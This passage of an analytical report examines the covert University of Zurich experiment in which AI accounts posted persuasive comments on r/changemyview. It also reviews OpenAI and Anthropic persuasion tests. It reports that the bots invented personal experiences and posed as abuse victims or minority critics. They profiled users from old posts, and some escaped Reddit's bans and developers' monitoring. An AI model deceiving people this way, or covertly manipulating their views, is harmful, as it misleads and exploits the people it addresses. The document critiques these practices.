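Other studies avoided this problem by including a comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a neutral chat. In their eight-week field experiment, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some people an unmodified chatbot. The Reddit team could have left a quarter of the posts without AI comments and checked how many of those posters awarded a delta to anyone. Without such a group, it is unclear how often the AI changed a mind that would otherwise have stayed the same, and how often it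 made an argument that a person would soon have made anyway.

For the human baseline, the researchers pooled direct replies from across the forum. They counted a reply as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which favors the humans. But pooling probably disadvantages them, because a post with 90 replies counts nine times as much in the human figure as a post with ten, whereas the AI normally replied to each post once.

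Suppose one post attracts 10 human replies and another attracts 90, and each poster awards one delta. The pooled human rate is 2 in 100, or 2%. Now suppose a bot replies once to each post and has the same chance of success as any of the people there. Its chance is 10% on the first post and 1.1% on the second, an average of 5.6%. The bot appears nearly three times as persuasive as people, although it is no better.

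The size of this distortion on the real forum is unknown. It exists only if deltas increase more slowly than replies, which is likely because posters can answer only so many people and late commenters earn fewer deltas. Comparing the AI's comment with the human replies under the same post would remove the distortion, and Jaidka and Ahmed list that comparison as a priority for future work.

The baseline also depends heavily on which comments are counted. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) reports that counterarguments in another collection of the forum's discussions typically succeed 10% to 15% of the time. Against that range, the personalized AI would look only 1.2 to 1.8 times as successful as people, and the community-aligned AI would look less successful than people. But the collection may contain an unusually large share of successful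 arguments, so its rate is not necessarily a better baseline than 2.7%.

Some differences put the AI at a disadvantage. People can pick posts they have something to say about, while the bots replied to whatever passed the filter. According to The Atlantic, the comparison also assumes that no other users were getting help from AI. If some were, and AI does make comments more persuasive, the human baseline is too high and the AI's lead is larger than it seems.

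### The posts that disappeared

The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, a loss of 55%, because it discarded every post that was later deleted. *I understand your perspective* (2026) removed deleted and unusable entries from an older collection of 20,626 posts and lost only 2.3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the older collection comes from before 2016 and its compilers gathered posts differently. Still, the Reddit team's loss is large enough to need an explanation, which the draft does not give.

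Whether a post is deleted probably depends on how the poster reacts. Moderators who enforce the forum's rules on open-mindedness and prompt replies will tend to remove posts by people who refuse to reconsider or never answer, and such people rarely award deltas. Discarding their posts would make the AI look more successful than it was. Deletion could also make the AI look less successful, if some people were persuaded and then deleted their posts out of embarrassment.

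Munger calls this "classic post-treatment bias", meaning that the researchers selected cases based on something that happened after the AI commented and that the comment may have influenced. He suggests that this bias could explain the entire effect. The draft's numbers allow a rough check of that claim.

If the three conditions were equal in size, the reported rates imply

(478 / 3) × (0.180 + 0.168 + 0.090) ≈ 70 deltas.

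Only one division of the 478 posts fits all the published rates and intervals: 29 deltas from 161 personalized comments, 27 from 161 generic ones and 14 from 156 community-aligned ones, for a total of 70 deltas. The near-equal group sizes suggest that no condition lost far more posts than another, so the deletions probably did little damage to the comparison among the AI conditions.

Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would be 70 in 1,061, or 6.6%, which is still 2.4 times the human baseline. Only the community-aligned rate, at about 4%, would no longer be clearly higher than the human one. The deleted posts therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the AI and human rates.

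They could explain it in combination with the pooled baseline. A factor of 2.4 is smaller than the distortion in the invented example with 10 and 90 replies. The researchers do not say whether they also removed human comments on deleted posts before calculating the baseline. If they left those comments in, 6.6% may be a fairer figure to compare with 2.7% than the 14.6% that the AI achieved on the surviving posts.

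### Seventy deltas or 137

The researchers later gave a different total, saying in a Reddit statement quoted by 404 Media that their comments had earned 137 deltas. 404 Media reports 1,783 comments, which makes the success rate 7.7%, less than half the rates in the draft for the personalized and generic conditions.

| Comments counted | Deltas | Comments | Success rate | Multiple of the human baseline |
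|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the draft's analysis | 70 | 478 | 14.6% | 5.4 |
| Those on all posts in the draft, if deleted posts gave none | 70 | 1,061 | 6.6% | 2.4 |
| All comments reported later | 137 | 1,783 | 7.7% | 2.8 |

If both totals are right, the 1,305 comments outside the analysis earned 67 deltas, a rate of 5.1%. The draft does not mention the total of 137, so the reasons it doesn't match the published rates can only be inferred.

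Deleted posts are an obvious possible reason for the lower delta rate, since a poster who leaves early has little time to award a delta. Comments from accounts that Reddit had hidden must have lowered the rate too. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. Across the 33 accounts in their archive, that would be at least 198 deltas, so the range presumably covers only the 13 accounts that stayed active. Dividing 137 deltas among those 13 gives 10.5 each, which fits the range and suggests that the hidden accounts earned few or none. Some comments also appeared in other subreddits, and others may have been posted after the draft was written.

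Repeated replies in the same discussion are a less likely cause. The archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions, about one each. Even if all 251 comments missing from the archive were follow-ups, excluding them would raise the rate only to 8.9%.

The 7.7% figure underestimates persuasiveness because it includes comments that hardly anybody could see. The draft's rates are probably too high because they leave out the posts where persuasion was least likely. The true rate for visible comments on all posts probably lies between 7.7% and the draft's rates.

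### What else could have earned the deltas

Even if the models did outperform human commenters, they may not have argued better. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 64.7% of the AI comments appealed to direct personal experience, which the models must have invented. They could do this for any topic, while an honest person could only use experiences they had actually had. Nobody has published a comparison of delta rates for comments with and without invented experience. Such a comparison would only be suggestive, because the models may have invented experiences mainly on topics where personal stories work well.

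The AI's comments also reflected more effort than most people would put into a reply. Each was chosen as the best of 16 drafts, and the median length was 226 words. *How to not earn a delta*, a summary of earlier research on the forum, reports that longer comments tended to earn more deltas. The human baseline includes every direct reply that users posted, however brief. Comparing the AI's comments with human ones of similar length would be a fairer test of argumentative skill. For someone worried about real influence campaigns, however, the ease with which AI can produce such comments is part of the threat, so there is no reason to adjust for it.

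Speed may also have helped, because the bots usually replied within about half an hour. The researchers say their results held up when they accounted for the time between a post and its comments. This makes speed an unlikely explanation for most of the lead, but they give no figures for the check. Time is also an imperfect substitute for a comment's position among the replies, because a comment made after twenty minutes may be the fifteenth on a popular post or the first on a quiet one.

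A delta may also reflect courtesy or partial agreement. The deltas in the discussion that the Reddit team chose to illustrate its method look more like concessions than changes of mind. The original poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects with staff shortages. One commenter earned a delta for raising factors the poster had overlooked, and another for arguing that all teachers should earn more. The poster did not clearly abandon the original proposal in either reply.

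Human commenters also earn deltas for concessions, so concessions alone cannot explain the AI's lead. They would matter if the AI were especially good at winning them, perhaps by first granting part of the poster's case. Jaidka and Ahmed found some agreement or acknowledgement in 72.6% of the AI comments, but disagreement in 93.3%. The draft reports no follow-up with posters, so there is no way to tell how many still held their revised view a week later.

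Two other criticisms are weaker. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, suggest that the bots may have been persuading other bots. That is possible, but they don't estimate how many original posters were automated. The CMV Mod Team doubted that the findings were sound because the experiment used several models, but it could still measure how well the whole system did.

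### Whether anybody noticed

The researchers took the lack of complaints from users as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. Reddit's early shadow bans are evidence against this.

The researchers said in a statement that 21 of their 34 accounts had been banned, and The Washington Post repeated that figure. It matches the moderators' notice, which lists 13 accounts as still active. The researchers attributed the bans to automated spam filters. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts".

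Reddit banned 62% of the accounts within two weeks, a poor result for a network said to blend in. But it did not recognize that the accounts were part of an experiment, and the remaining 13 kept posting for months. An operator who can replace banned accounts cheaply might consider that good enough.

The users' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forum's rules discourage public accusations. When the moderators disclosed the experiment, they had to explain that users could discuss the fake accounts in that thread without breaking Rule 3. A user who suspected that a commenter was a bot had reason to keep quiet or report it privately. The draft does not mention private reports, although 404 Media reports that the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it.

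Nobody asked the Reddit posters whether they thought they were talking to a person. In the debate experiment, the researchers asked every participant that question, and about three in four recognized GPT-4. The Reddit posters may have been less alert because they had no reason to be suspicious, or some may have had doubts but judged the argument on its merits.

### What the experiment does establish

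Even without a baseline, the results show that machine-written comments earned deltas from people who, in most cases, presumably thought a human had written them. Dozens of posters, and perhaps more than a hundred, publicly acknowledged that an AI comment had changed their view at least in part, on a forum that bans undisclosed AI. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the result fits laboratory findings in which AI is more persuasive than most people. That agreement makes a real advantage over typical commenters plausible, but it does not help estimate the size of that advantage.

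The comparisons among the AI conditions are more reliable. The generic system's success rate was 7.8 points higher than that of the community-aligned system, which used GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. The 95% interval, calculated from the reconstructed counts, runs from about 0.5 to 15 points. The different mix of models may explain the gap instead of the training, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a model learns to persuade by imitating people who have persuaded others.

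The experiment detected no clear benefit from personalization. The personalized system earned two more deltas than the generic one from the same number of posts, a difference of 1.2 percentage points with an interval from about −7 to +9.5. Its odds of earning a delta were an estimated 9% higher, with an interval from 39% lower to 94% higher. That range includes both the 49% increase from the GPT-4 debates and the much smaller benefit found in the study of 707 political issues, so the Reddit experiment cannot settle the disagreement between them.

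The result also concerns five traits that a model guessed from old comments, and some guesses may have been wrong. Accurate or more detailed information might have helped more. If the true benefit was 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed about 15,000 usable posts in each of the two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the rate they collected usable posts, that would have taken about 20 years.

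## How the moderators, the university and Reddit responded

The researchers had planned to end the experiment with a debrief, telling people that they had been part of a study. They deserve some credit for coming forward when nobody had exposed them. But they had already finished collecting data when they wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, so it was too late for the moderators to protect anyone.

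The moderators asked the researchers to apologize and not to publish. They had already apologized for breaking the forum's rule on AI comments, but according to LucidLeviathan, a moderator who spoke to The Atlantic under that username, the researchers refused both requests.

### The complaint to the university

The CMV Mod Team then filed an ethics complaint with the university. The table sets its main demands beside what followed.

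| What the moderators asked of the university | What followed |
|---|---|
| Advise against publication and try to prevent it | The university defended publication. The researchers gave it up after the case became public. |
| Review how the study got through | The university announced an investigation but does not appear to have published any findings. |
| State its position publicly and apologize to users | It answered journalists' questions. The researchers later apologized, but the university apparently did not. |
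| Oversee AI experiments on people more strictly | The ethics committee promised stricter review. |
| Make researchers get moderators' permission before interacting with users | The committee promised to coordinate with online communities, which is weaker than requiring permission. |

The chair of the faculty's ethics committee replied to the moderators that a careful investigation had taken place, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee had no legal power to stop publication. The chair also passed on the researchers' view that their bot "did little harm".

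The university went on to argue for publication, writing that the project had yielded important insights, that risks such as trauma were minimal, and that suppressing the results would therefore be disproportionate. A university can, without contradiction, punish a breach of the rules and still want the findings known. Its judgement of the risk is harder to defend, because the people who had argued with the bots did not yet know they had done so, and nobody had asked how the comments had affected them.

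### From the public notice to the apology

On Saturday 26 April the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the experiment. They listed the 13 accounts that were still active and locked those accounts' comments, but left the comments up so that people could read them in context. They kept the researchers' names secret, as the researchers had asked, and warned that they would remove any speculation about the researchers' identities.

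The researchers answered some of the criticism through a Reddit account that the moderators had vetted. At first they defended the experiment, and The Washington Post quotes them as apologizing for any disruption while insisting that ethical conduct, user safety and transparency had guided "every decision".

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment on Monday 28 April and said the company was preparing legal demands. On Tuesday the university told Retraction Watch that the researchers had decided not to publish. By Wednesday the public link to their draft no longer worked.

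Within three days of the public notice, the researchers agreed to what they had refused in private for more than a month. The university said they had decided of their own accord. Reddit's threat, the press coverage and the forum users' anger all came within those three days, and no public evidence shows which mattered most. One researcher wrote to Giovanni Spitale, a University of Zurich scholar who studies AI disinformation, saying the team was receiving dozens of death threats. Spitale, who opposed experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge, showed the message to The Atlantic.

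The researchers later made a fuller apology in a post quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology" and promised never to use the dataset again. They regretted the discomfort the study might have caused and maintained that they had acted in good faith. In the passages quoted, they did not concede that they should have asked for consent.

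The moderators had wanted the paper stopped because they thought publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. This was a sensible argument, since academics build careers on papers. Stopping the paper punished the researchers but did little to keep its doubtful headline figure from spreading, because copies of the draft had already circulated. The figure remained public, though no journal's referees had reviewed it.

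### What the university changed

In its reply to the moderators, the university treated its investigation as finished. Days later it told reporters that the relevant authorities would now investigate the incidents "in detail" and would also examine how the university assesses such projects. The second inquiry sounds broader, but no results from it are publicly known.

The formal warning is also hard to interpret, because the university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began. The warning has little force unless the principal investigator who received it was a different person who still worked there.

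Stricter review has been promised, but Swiss law does not require any ethics review for an experiment on persuasion in an online forum. According to the University of Zurich's *Research involving Human Beings*, the law requires ethics approval only for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the body. For other studies, a project leader may ask for a review, for instance because a funder or journal insists on it. The committee can give stricter advice, but the Reddit team had already ignored its advice to follow the platform's rules. To stop a similar team, the university would have to make the committee's approval compulsory under its own rules.

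The same faculty committee's guidance, *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (University of Zurich, 2025), gives some idea of its standards five months after the scandal. Researchers must return to the committee if a change to their project would alter an answer on its ethics checklist to "yes" or "maybe". They should collect only the demographic data the study needs and, if they work abroad, find out whether a local ethics committee also has to agree. A team that switched to profiling Reddit users, many of them presumably outside Switzerland, would have had trouble following each of these rules. It is unclear whether the same wording applied in 2024.

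The guidance does not mention online communities or their moderators. The closest rule, for studies that deceive people with mock advertisements, is that researchers should get a real company's official permission before using its name. The committee may be keeping its promise case by case, or in other documents.

No result is known from the canton's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, either. She had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo asked. Her office, the Datenschutzbeauftragte des Kantons Zürich, covered a wide range of matters in its report on 2025, but none of the headings refers to Reddit or the experiment. The report may mention the experiment in passing, but a formal finding against a university would probably have had its own heading.

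### What Reddit did

Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it broke Reddit's user agreement and the forum's own rules. Reddit banned every account involved. According to Research Live, it also removed the AI-written comments, although the moderators had wanted them left up for a while so users could read them.

Lee told the forum that Reddit was contacting both the university and the research team with "formal legal demands". 404 Media took this to mean the company was considering legal action. Lee did not immediately respond when The Washington Post asked what the demands might involve. Nineteen months later, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have disclosed what the demands were or how they ended, and Reddit does not seem to have announced a lawsuit. The researchers had meanwhile given up the paper and the data, so Reddit may have had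 little left to demand.

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had refined its automated detection tools because of the incident, the only technical change Reddit has clearly tied to the case. The spokesperson also said Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, which fits its early shadow bans. Reddit gave no details of the refinements, so outsiders cannot judge whether the updated tools would have found the accounts that escaped those bans.

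On 5 May 2025, a week after Lee's statement, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company would use outside services to check whether users were human. A TechCrunch article reposted by Administrata presented the plan as a response to the kind of deception the experiment had exposed. The timing makes a connection likely, but in the passage quoted by Social Media Today, Huffman gave two other reasons, keeping Reddit human and meeting "evolving regulatory requirements". Some of those requirements concern users' ages rather than bots.

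Reddit announced firmer rules for bots on 25 March 2026, under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". PPC Land reported that the company would label permitted automated accounts, keep removing spam bots, make suspected bots easier to report, and ask suspicious accounts to prove that a human ran them. The labels were to appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Neither report links the rules to the Zurich experiment.

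The rules would make the experiment somewhat harder to repeat. Labels help only when an account's owner admits to using automation, which the Zurich team was determined not to do. Verification is a more serious obstacle, since a team would need a real person to vouch for each suspicious account. But in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots*, Huffman described the aim of verification as confirming "there is a person behind the account". People controlled the Zurich accounts and reviewed the comments. Verification can therefore show that a human controls an account without showing that the human wrote its posts.

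### Whether the study had to be secret

The researchers' main argument for secrecy was that a real manipulator would not warn anyone. They said earlier studies had put participants, who were often paid, in "highly artificial environments" that cannot show how users behave when they suspect nothing.

Later evidence partly supports them. In an eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, covert argument had far less effect than one open conversation, which confirms that results from staged conversations can mislead.

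The same experiment also shows that research volunteers may not know when someone is trying to persuade them. Its participants had presumably agreed to take part in a study without learning that their chatbot would argue with them. The people Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their experiments with expert persuaders likewise did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

Researchers have long used this kind of partial disclosure. Swissinfo cites the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation and defend some deception as unavoidable. For example, a team might tell volunteers that a study is about news consumption in general and reveal its interest in false news at the end. Murphy and Greene still expect people to know from the start that they are in a study.

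The Reddit team could have tried something similar by recruiting the forum's users for a months-long study of online discussion, without telling them which replies came from a machine. There would have been fewer volunteers, and they might have been more alert than ordinary users. The forum would also have had to accept that other people would read the bots' comments without having agreed to take part.

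A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's first article suggested that the researchers could have asked the forum in general terms whether it would tolerate deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader drew on the ethicist Sissela Bok, who argues that a society can consent to a type of secret, such as war plans, without learning each one. The reader expected most users to refuse, which is probably right.

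The researchers could have told the moderators about the study and still kept it secret from users. The moderators say they would have refused permission, and this seems a likelier reason for not asking them than any scientific one. A refusal would have prevented the experiment on that forum, but researchers could still have studied the question in other ways.

The researchers also did not need to invent rape survivors or profile people's ethnicity and politics to keep the experiment secret. Readers would have been just as unprepared for an unlabelled comment that argued from public facts. The researchers could reply that real manipulators lie about who they are, so a realistic test has to include such lies. But an experiment that copies a manipulator more closely also does more of the same harm, so it needs a stronger justification.

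The team never set up a fair comparison between AI and human commenters. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the project's scientific quality was "more than dubious" and that bad science is bad ethics. His point is that researchers who use people without permission owe them at least a study that can answer its question.

However, the moderators went too far in claiming that the research "demonstrates nothing new". They pointed out that OpenAI had run a similar test on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. Andrew Lensen, a New Zealand AI researcher, also cited OpenAI's test, telling RNZ (2025) that people had scored human and AI replies without knowing which were which. That method harms nobody on the forum, but it measures what paid or recruited readers think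 of an argument. The Reddit team measured whether the person who held the view changed it, even partly, which is closer to what anyone worried about manipulation wants to know.

### What research ethics allows without consent

Several of the team's critics accept that researchers may sometimes go without informed consent. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can justify deception. Matt Hodgkinson, who works for the Directory of Open Access Journals, agreed that deception can be acceptable but doubted that it was reasonable here, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

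The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out the four usual conditions in an August 2025 Horizons interview, *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*. She added that research within a community also needs the agreement of whoever is in charge of that community. The rule was meant for rural communities, but Hurst also applies it to schools, where researchers ask the administration first. She sees Reddit's moderators as being in the same position as a school administration.

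| Condition | How the Reddit experiment compares |
|---|---|
| The study exposes people only to the risks of daily life | Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably ruled this out. |
| No other method can answer the question | Consented studies can answer much of it, though not exactly how unsuspecting forum users react. |
| The likely knowledge is worth the waiver | The question was important, but the design could not settle the comparison with humans. |
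| Researchers tell people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data | Users learned of the study on 26 April. The team later abandoned the whole dataset. |
| The community's authority agrees | The team did not ask. |

Other guidelines are similar. The Zurich committee's guidance quotes a rule of the Swiss Psychological Society that permits deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no alternative without deception exists. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, allows studies without full consent if any hidden risk is minimal. It also wants researchers to tell participants the truth afterwards, whenever possible, and to give them the right to withdraw.

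The debrief is the easiest part of the researchers' conduct to defend, because the moderators' wait for the university's answer caused part of the delay. The researchers still handled it poorly. A person who argued with a bot in November waited about five months to learn of it. The researchers knew which posts they had replied to and could have written to each poster once data collection ended. There is no sign that they did so, or offered anyone the chance to withdraw before the scandal.

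Hurst said she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debrief with the right to opt out, but admitted that she might not have foreseen a model posing as an abuse victim. That is a fair defence of the ethics committee, but it does not excuse the researchers, who wrote a prompt that permitted invented personas and then had months to read the results.

### How much harm it did

One can reasonably argue that the harm was small. People come to r/changemyview for counterarguments, and the bots' comments made up a tiny part of the forum's traffic. The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments and found most reasonable and some persuasive. The researchers had no commercial motive and did not try to promote any one political position, since the bots opposed whatever view the poster held.

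Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the label "low risk" and wrote on Bluesky that the forum's reaction was evidence of harm. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that the experiment made him feel violated. He had largely abandoned social media before he found the forum, which he considered a safe place to exchange ideas.

The distress was a foreseeable consequence of the study's design, even if it came from learning about the bots rather than from the bots themselves, because researchers who deceive people have a duty to tell them. If such distress didn't count against a study, covert research would look most ethical when nobody ever discovered it.

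Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was more concerned about the forum as a whole. She asked whether it could still serve its purpose if people can no longer trust that they are talking to a human. One of Retraction Watch's readers countered that such trust was already misplaced. The reader has a point, because other operators have surely run undisclosed bots on Reddit without telling the moderators afterwards. MacGregor himself thought the affair had usefully drawn attention to the problem, but a warning would have done that without a thousand or more fake comments. Gilbert's fear is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether users left or trusted one another less.

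The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers who study technology companies, pointed out in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the bots misrepresented the marginalized groups they impersonated, whom the debate had mostly overlooked. A comment from a fictitious Black critic of Black Lives Matter gives readers false evidence of what Black people think, and many of them will never have seen the moderators' notice. Critics of the profiling made a similar complaint on behalf of the original posters, who had invited strangers to challenge an opinion but not to search their old posts for clues to their ethnicity.

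The coalition also feared for other researchers, because companies cite ethics scandals when they restrict access to data. One of the moderators, DuhChappers, told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who approached it first, and pointed to a list of studies it had taken part in. The moderators accepted research that observed users but objected to manipulating them. Sprumont likewise thought that deliberately breaking the rules on which a community had built its trust was worse than the deception alone.

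### The comparison with Facebook

The obvious precedent is Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment. For one week in 2012, the company made some users' news feeds more or less positive to test whether this would change what they posted, and found a slight effect. When the study became widely known in 2014, academics, lawyers and politicians attacked the company for secretly manipulating people. Facebook defended the purpose of the research but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way.

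Fiesler told The Atlantic that the Facebook study paled beside the Reddit one, which "felt a lot more personal". The designs of the two studies support her description. Facebook changed which of their real friends' posts users saw. The Reddit team invented people who addressed individual users directly, and in one condition a model first built a profile of each user. Facebook also experimented on its own service, while the Reddit team broke the rules of someone else's. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, called the Reddit experiment the worst violation of internet-research ethics she had ever seen.

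The university's researchers behaved better in one respect, because they told the moderators within weeks of finishing, while Facebook's users had to wait about two years to find out. The Reddit team lost its paper and its data, but Facebook published its results. The coalition believes that companies are probably running many more covert experiments with generative AI, under even less oversight than academics face. It wants regulators to require anyone who experiments on the public to disclose it, whether they are scientists, companies or "some random person with a large language model".

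## How the model developers responded and treated persuasion as a risk

There is no known public statement about the Reddit experiment from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models wrote the comments. Retraction Watch quoted none of them in its first report, and the CMV Mod Team mentioned OpenAI only to cite its persuasion test as a more ethical design. A spokesperson may have commented somewhere less prominent, so calling this a refusal to comment would be unfair.

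In April 2024, Anthropic wrote that studying persuasion "in the wild" might mean running scenarios such as AI-generated disinformation campaigns, which would be unethical because of the risk of real-world harm. When the moderators told their users about the Reddit experiment a year later, this was still the closest thing to a developer's view of such research. The Reddit team was not running a disinformation campaign in the usual sense, because it had no message to spread, but its invented identities misled readers in a similar way.

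### What the usage rules covered

Anthropic's rules, as the company described them in that post, prohibited what the Reddit team later did with Claude. Customers could not present Claude's output as human-written or use it for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which usually means running a network of fake accounts. The team passed off every comment as human-written, and operating 34 accounts under invented identities comes close to coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Anthropic may have reworded its rules before the comments began in November 2024. Its summary did not mention profiling, so it is less clear whether the rules also barred guessing a stranger's ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

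OpenAI's descriptions of its rules focus on politics. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, refers to a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. Much of the Reddit experiment falls outside these rules, because the bots opposed whatever view a poster held and many of the topics were not political. A comment attacking Black Lives Matter under a false racial identity is harder to place outside them, since most people would call it an attempt to manipulate a political view.

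Such rules work only if the company notices a violation. The Reddit team generated nearly 17,000 drafts over about four months, and evidently neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped it. A request to argue against a Reddit post would have looked much like one from a student preparing for a debate, and the profiling prompt included a false assurance that the users had consented. Meta was even less able to detect misuse, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computer, where Meta cannot monitor it.

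### OpenAI's test on downloaded posts

OpenAI also used r/changemyview, but only as a source of old posts. It collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply, from a person or a model, and used a rubric to rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI used 3,000 such ratings to calculate what it called a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen model reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one.

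OpenAI published the results in system cards, documents that describe its tests of a new model. The table gives the scores from the *o1 System Card* of September 2024. The two o1 models had their safety measures in place.

| Model | Chance of outscoring a human reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% |
| o1-mini | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% |

o1-preview scored 75.7% without its safety measures, which gives no sign that those measures made its arguments less persuasive. OpenAI published the scores without margins of error. If it divided the 3,000 ratings evenly among the six model versions and the humans, each score would have a margin of error of about three points, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview could be due to chance.

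OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported in January 2025 that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between 80% and 90%. GPT-4o had scored slightly below that range four months earlier. GPT-4o's rise could come from a newer release of the model, or from different evaluators or posts.

The evaluators graded replies and did not report whether their own opinions had changed, so a score of 80% does not mean that a model changes the minds of 80% of its readers. A reader can give an argument full marks and still disagree with it. The 64.4% from the GPT-4 debates looks similar, but it came from comparing people's opinions.

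OpenAI's percentile differs from the one in the Reddit team's draft, where two of the three kinds of AI comment ranked around the 99th percentile, but both results can be right because the comparisons were different. OpenAI compared individual AI replies with individual human replies, while the Reddit team compared its system's success rate with the success rates of individual users. Few people write a good reply every time, so a writer who beats 80% of replies on average probably ranks above much more than 80% of people. OpenAI also used human replies that it had picked for being persuasive, whereas the Reddit team used users' full records, including their failures.

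OpenAI said it would see "clear superhuman performance" only well above the 95th percentile, which may be an almost impossible standard on a five-point scale. If 10% of the human replies get a 5, a model that gets a 5 every time beats the other 90% and ties with that 10%. Its highest possible score is then 95% if a tie counts as half a win, or 90% if a tie counts as a loss. OpenAI does not explain how it treated ties.

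Based on this test and three smaller ones, OpenAI rated o3-mini's persuasion risk "medium". It described the model's arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human ones, which is odd because the model's replies outscored persuasive human replies at least 80% of the time. It also said that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers. None of the tests it describes included a separate group of top writers, so this conclusion seems to rest on the 95% threshold.

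### Anthropic's test of single messages

Anthropic's 2024 experiment was closer to the academic studies, because it measured whether readers' opinions changed. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim for and against each. For each claim, three people wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. In all, 3,832 people took part.

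Within each of two size classes, newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones. Human arguments were the most persuasive on average, but not significantly more so than those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. Anthropic described Opus as "roughly as persuasive as humans", although the lack of a significant difference does not establish that.

The study's design probably made Claude look less persuasive than it would be in use. Anthropic averaged its results over all four prompts, although anyone trying to persuade people would pick the best one. It also tested only single messages, and later experiments found conversations considerably more persuasive.

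The control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their answers. This shows that people were not clicking at random, but not how much their answers to an open question would change if they answered it twice, or how many readers reported a change because they thought the researchers wanted one. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of readers trying to please the researchers.

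The most persuasive prompt was one that let Claude make up facts and sources. Fabrication did not help in the later study of 707 political issues. The topics may explain the difference, because readers who know little about the rules for space exploration cannot recognize an invented statistic, and the model may have had fewer real ones to offer. This is a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and formats.

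Anthropic also tried having models judge persuasiveness, and found that their scores correlated poorly with human judgements. The Reddit experiment also relied on a model as judge, using it to choose the winner of a tournament among 16 drafts. If that model was no better a judge than the ones Anthropic tried, the tournament may have added little to the comments' success. The Reddit team used newer models, though, which may have been better judges.

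Anthropic's documented response to the debate study was small. Within weeks of the preprint, Anthropic cited it as an example of interactive, personalized research and said it was extending its own work to dialogue, but did not say that the study had prompted this.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The original version of OpenAI's safety rules, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each risk was rated on a scale from "low" to "critical". OpenAI's system card for *Deep research*, a web-browsing research tool, explains that under those rules the company could release a model only if its safeguards kept every risk, including persuasion, at "medium" or below.

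OpenAI began to doubt its persuasion tests before the Reddit experiment came to light. The company wrote in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*, dated 27 February 2025, that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented over time. It cited influence operations on its own platform, which often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence.

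The r/changemyview test was already missing from that card. In the two remaining tests, a model tried to talk GPT-4o into donating money or saying a secret word. GPT-4.5 obtained a donation in 57% of conversations, often by asking for only two or three dollars of the $100 that GPT-4o supposedly had. These tests are cheap to run and harm nobody, but a model's success at persuading another model is weak evidence that it can persuade people.

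On 15 April 2025, eleven days before the moderators' public notice, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It gave several reasons:

- It already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, and investigated misuse.
- It thought many persuasion risks needed solutions at the level of society, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.
- The framework now covered only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and persuasion did not meet its criteria.

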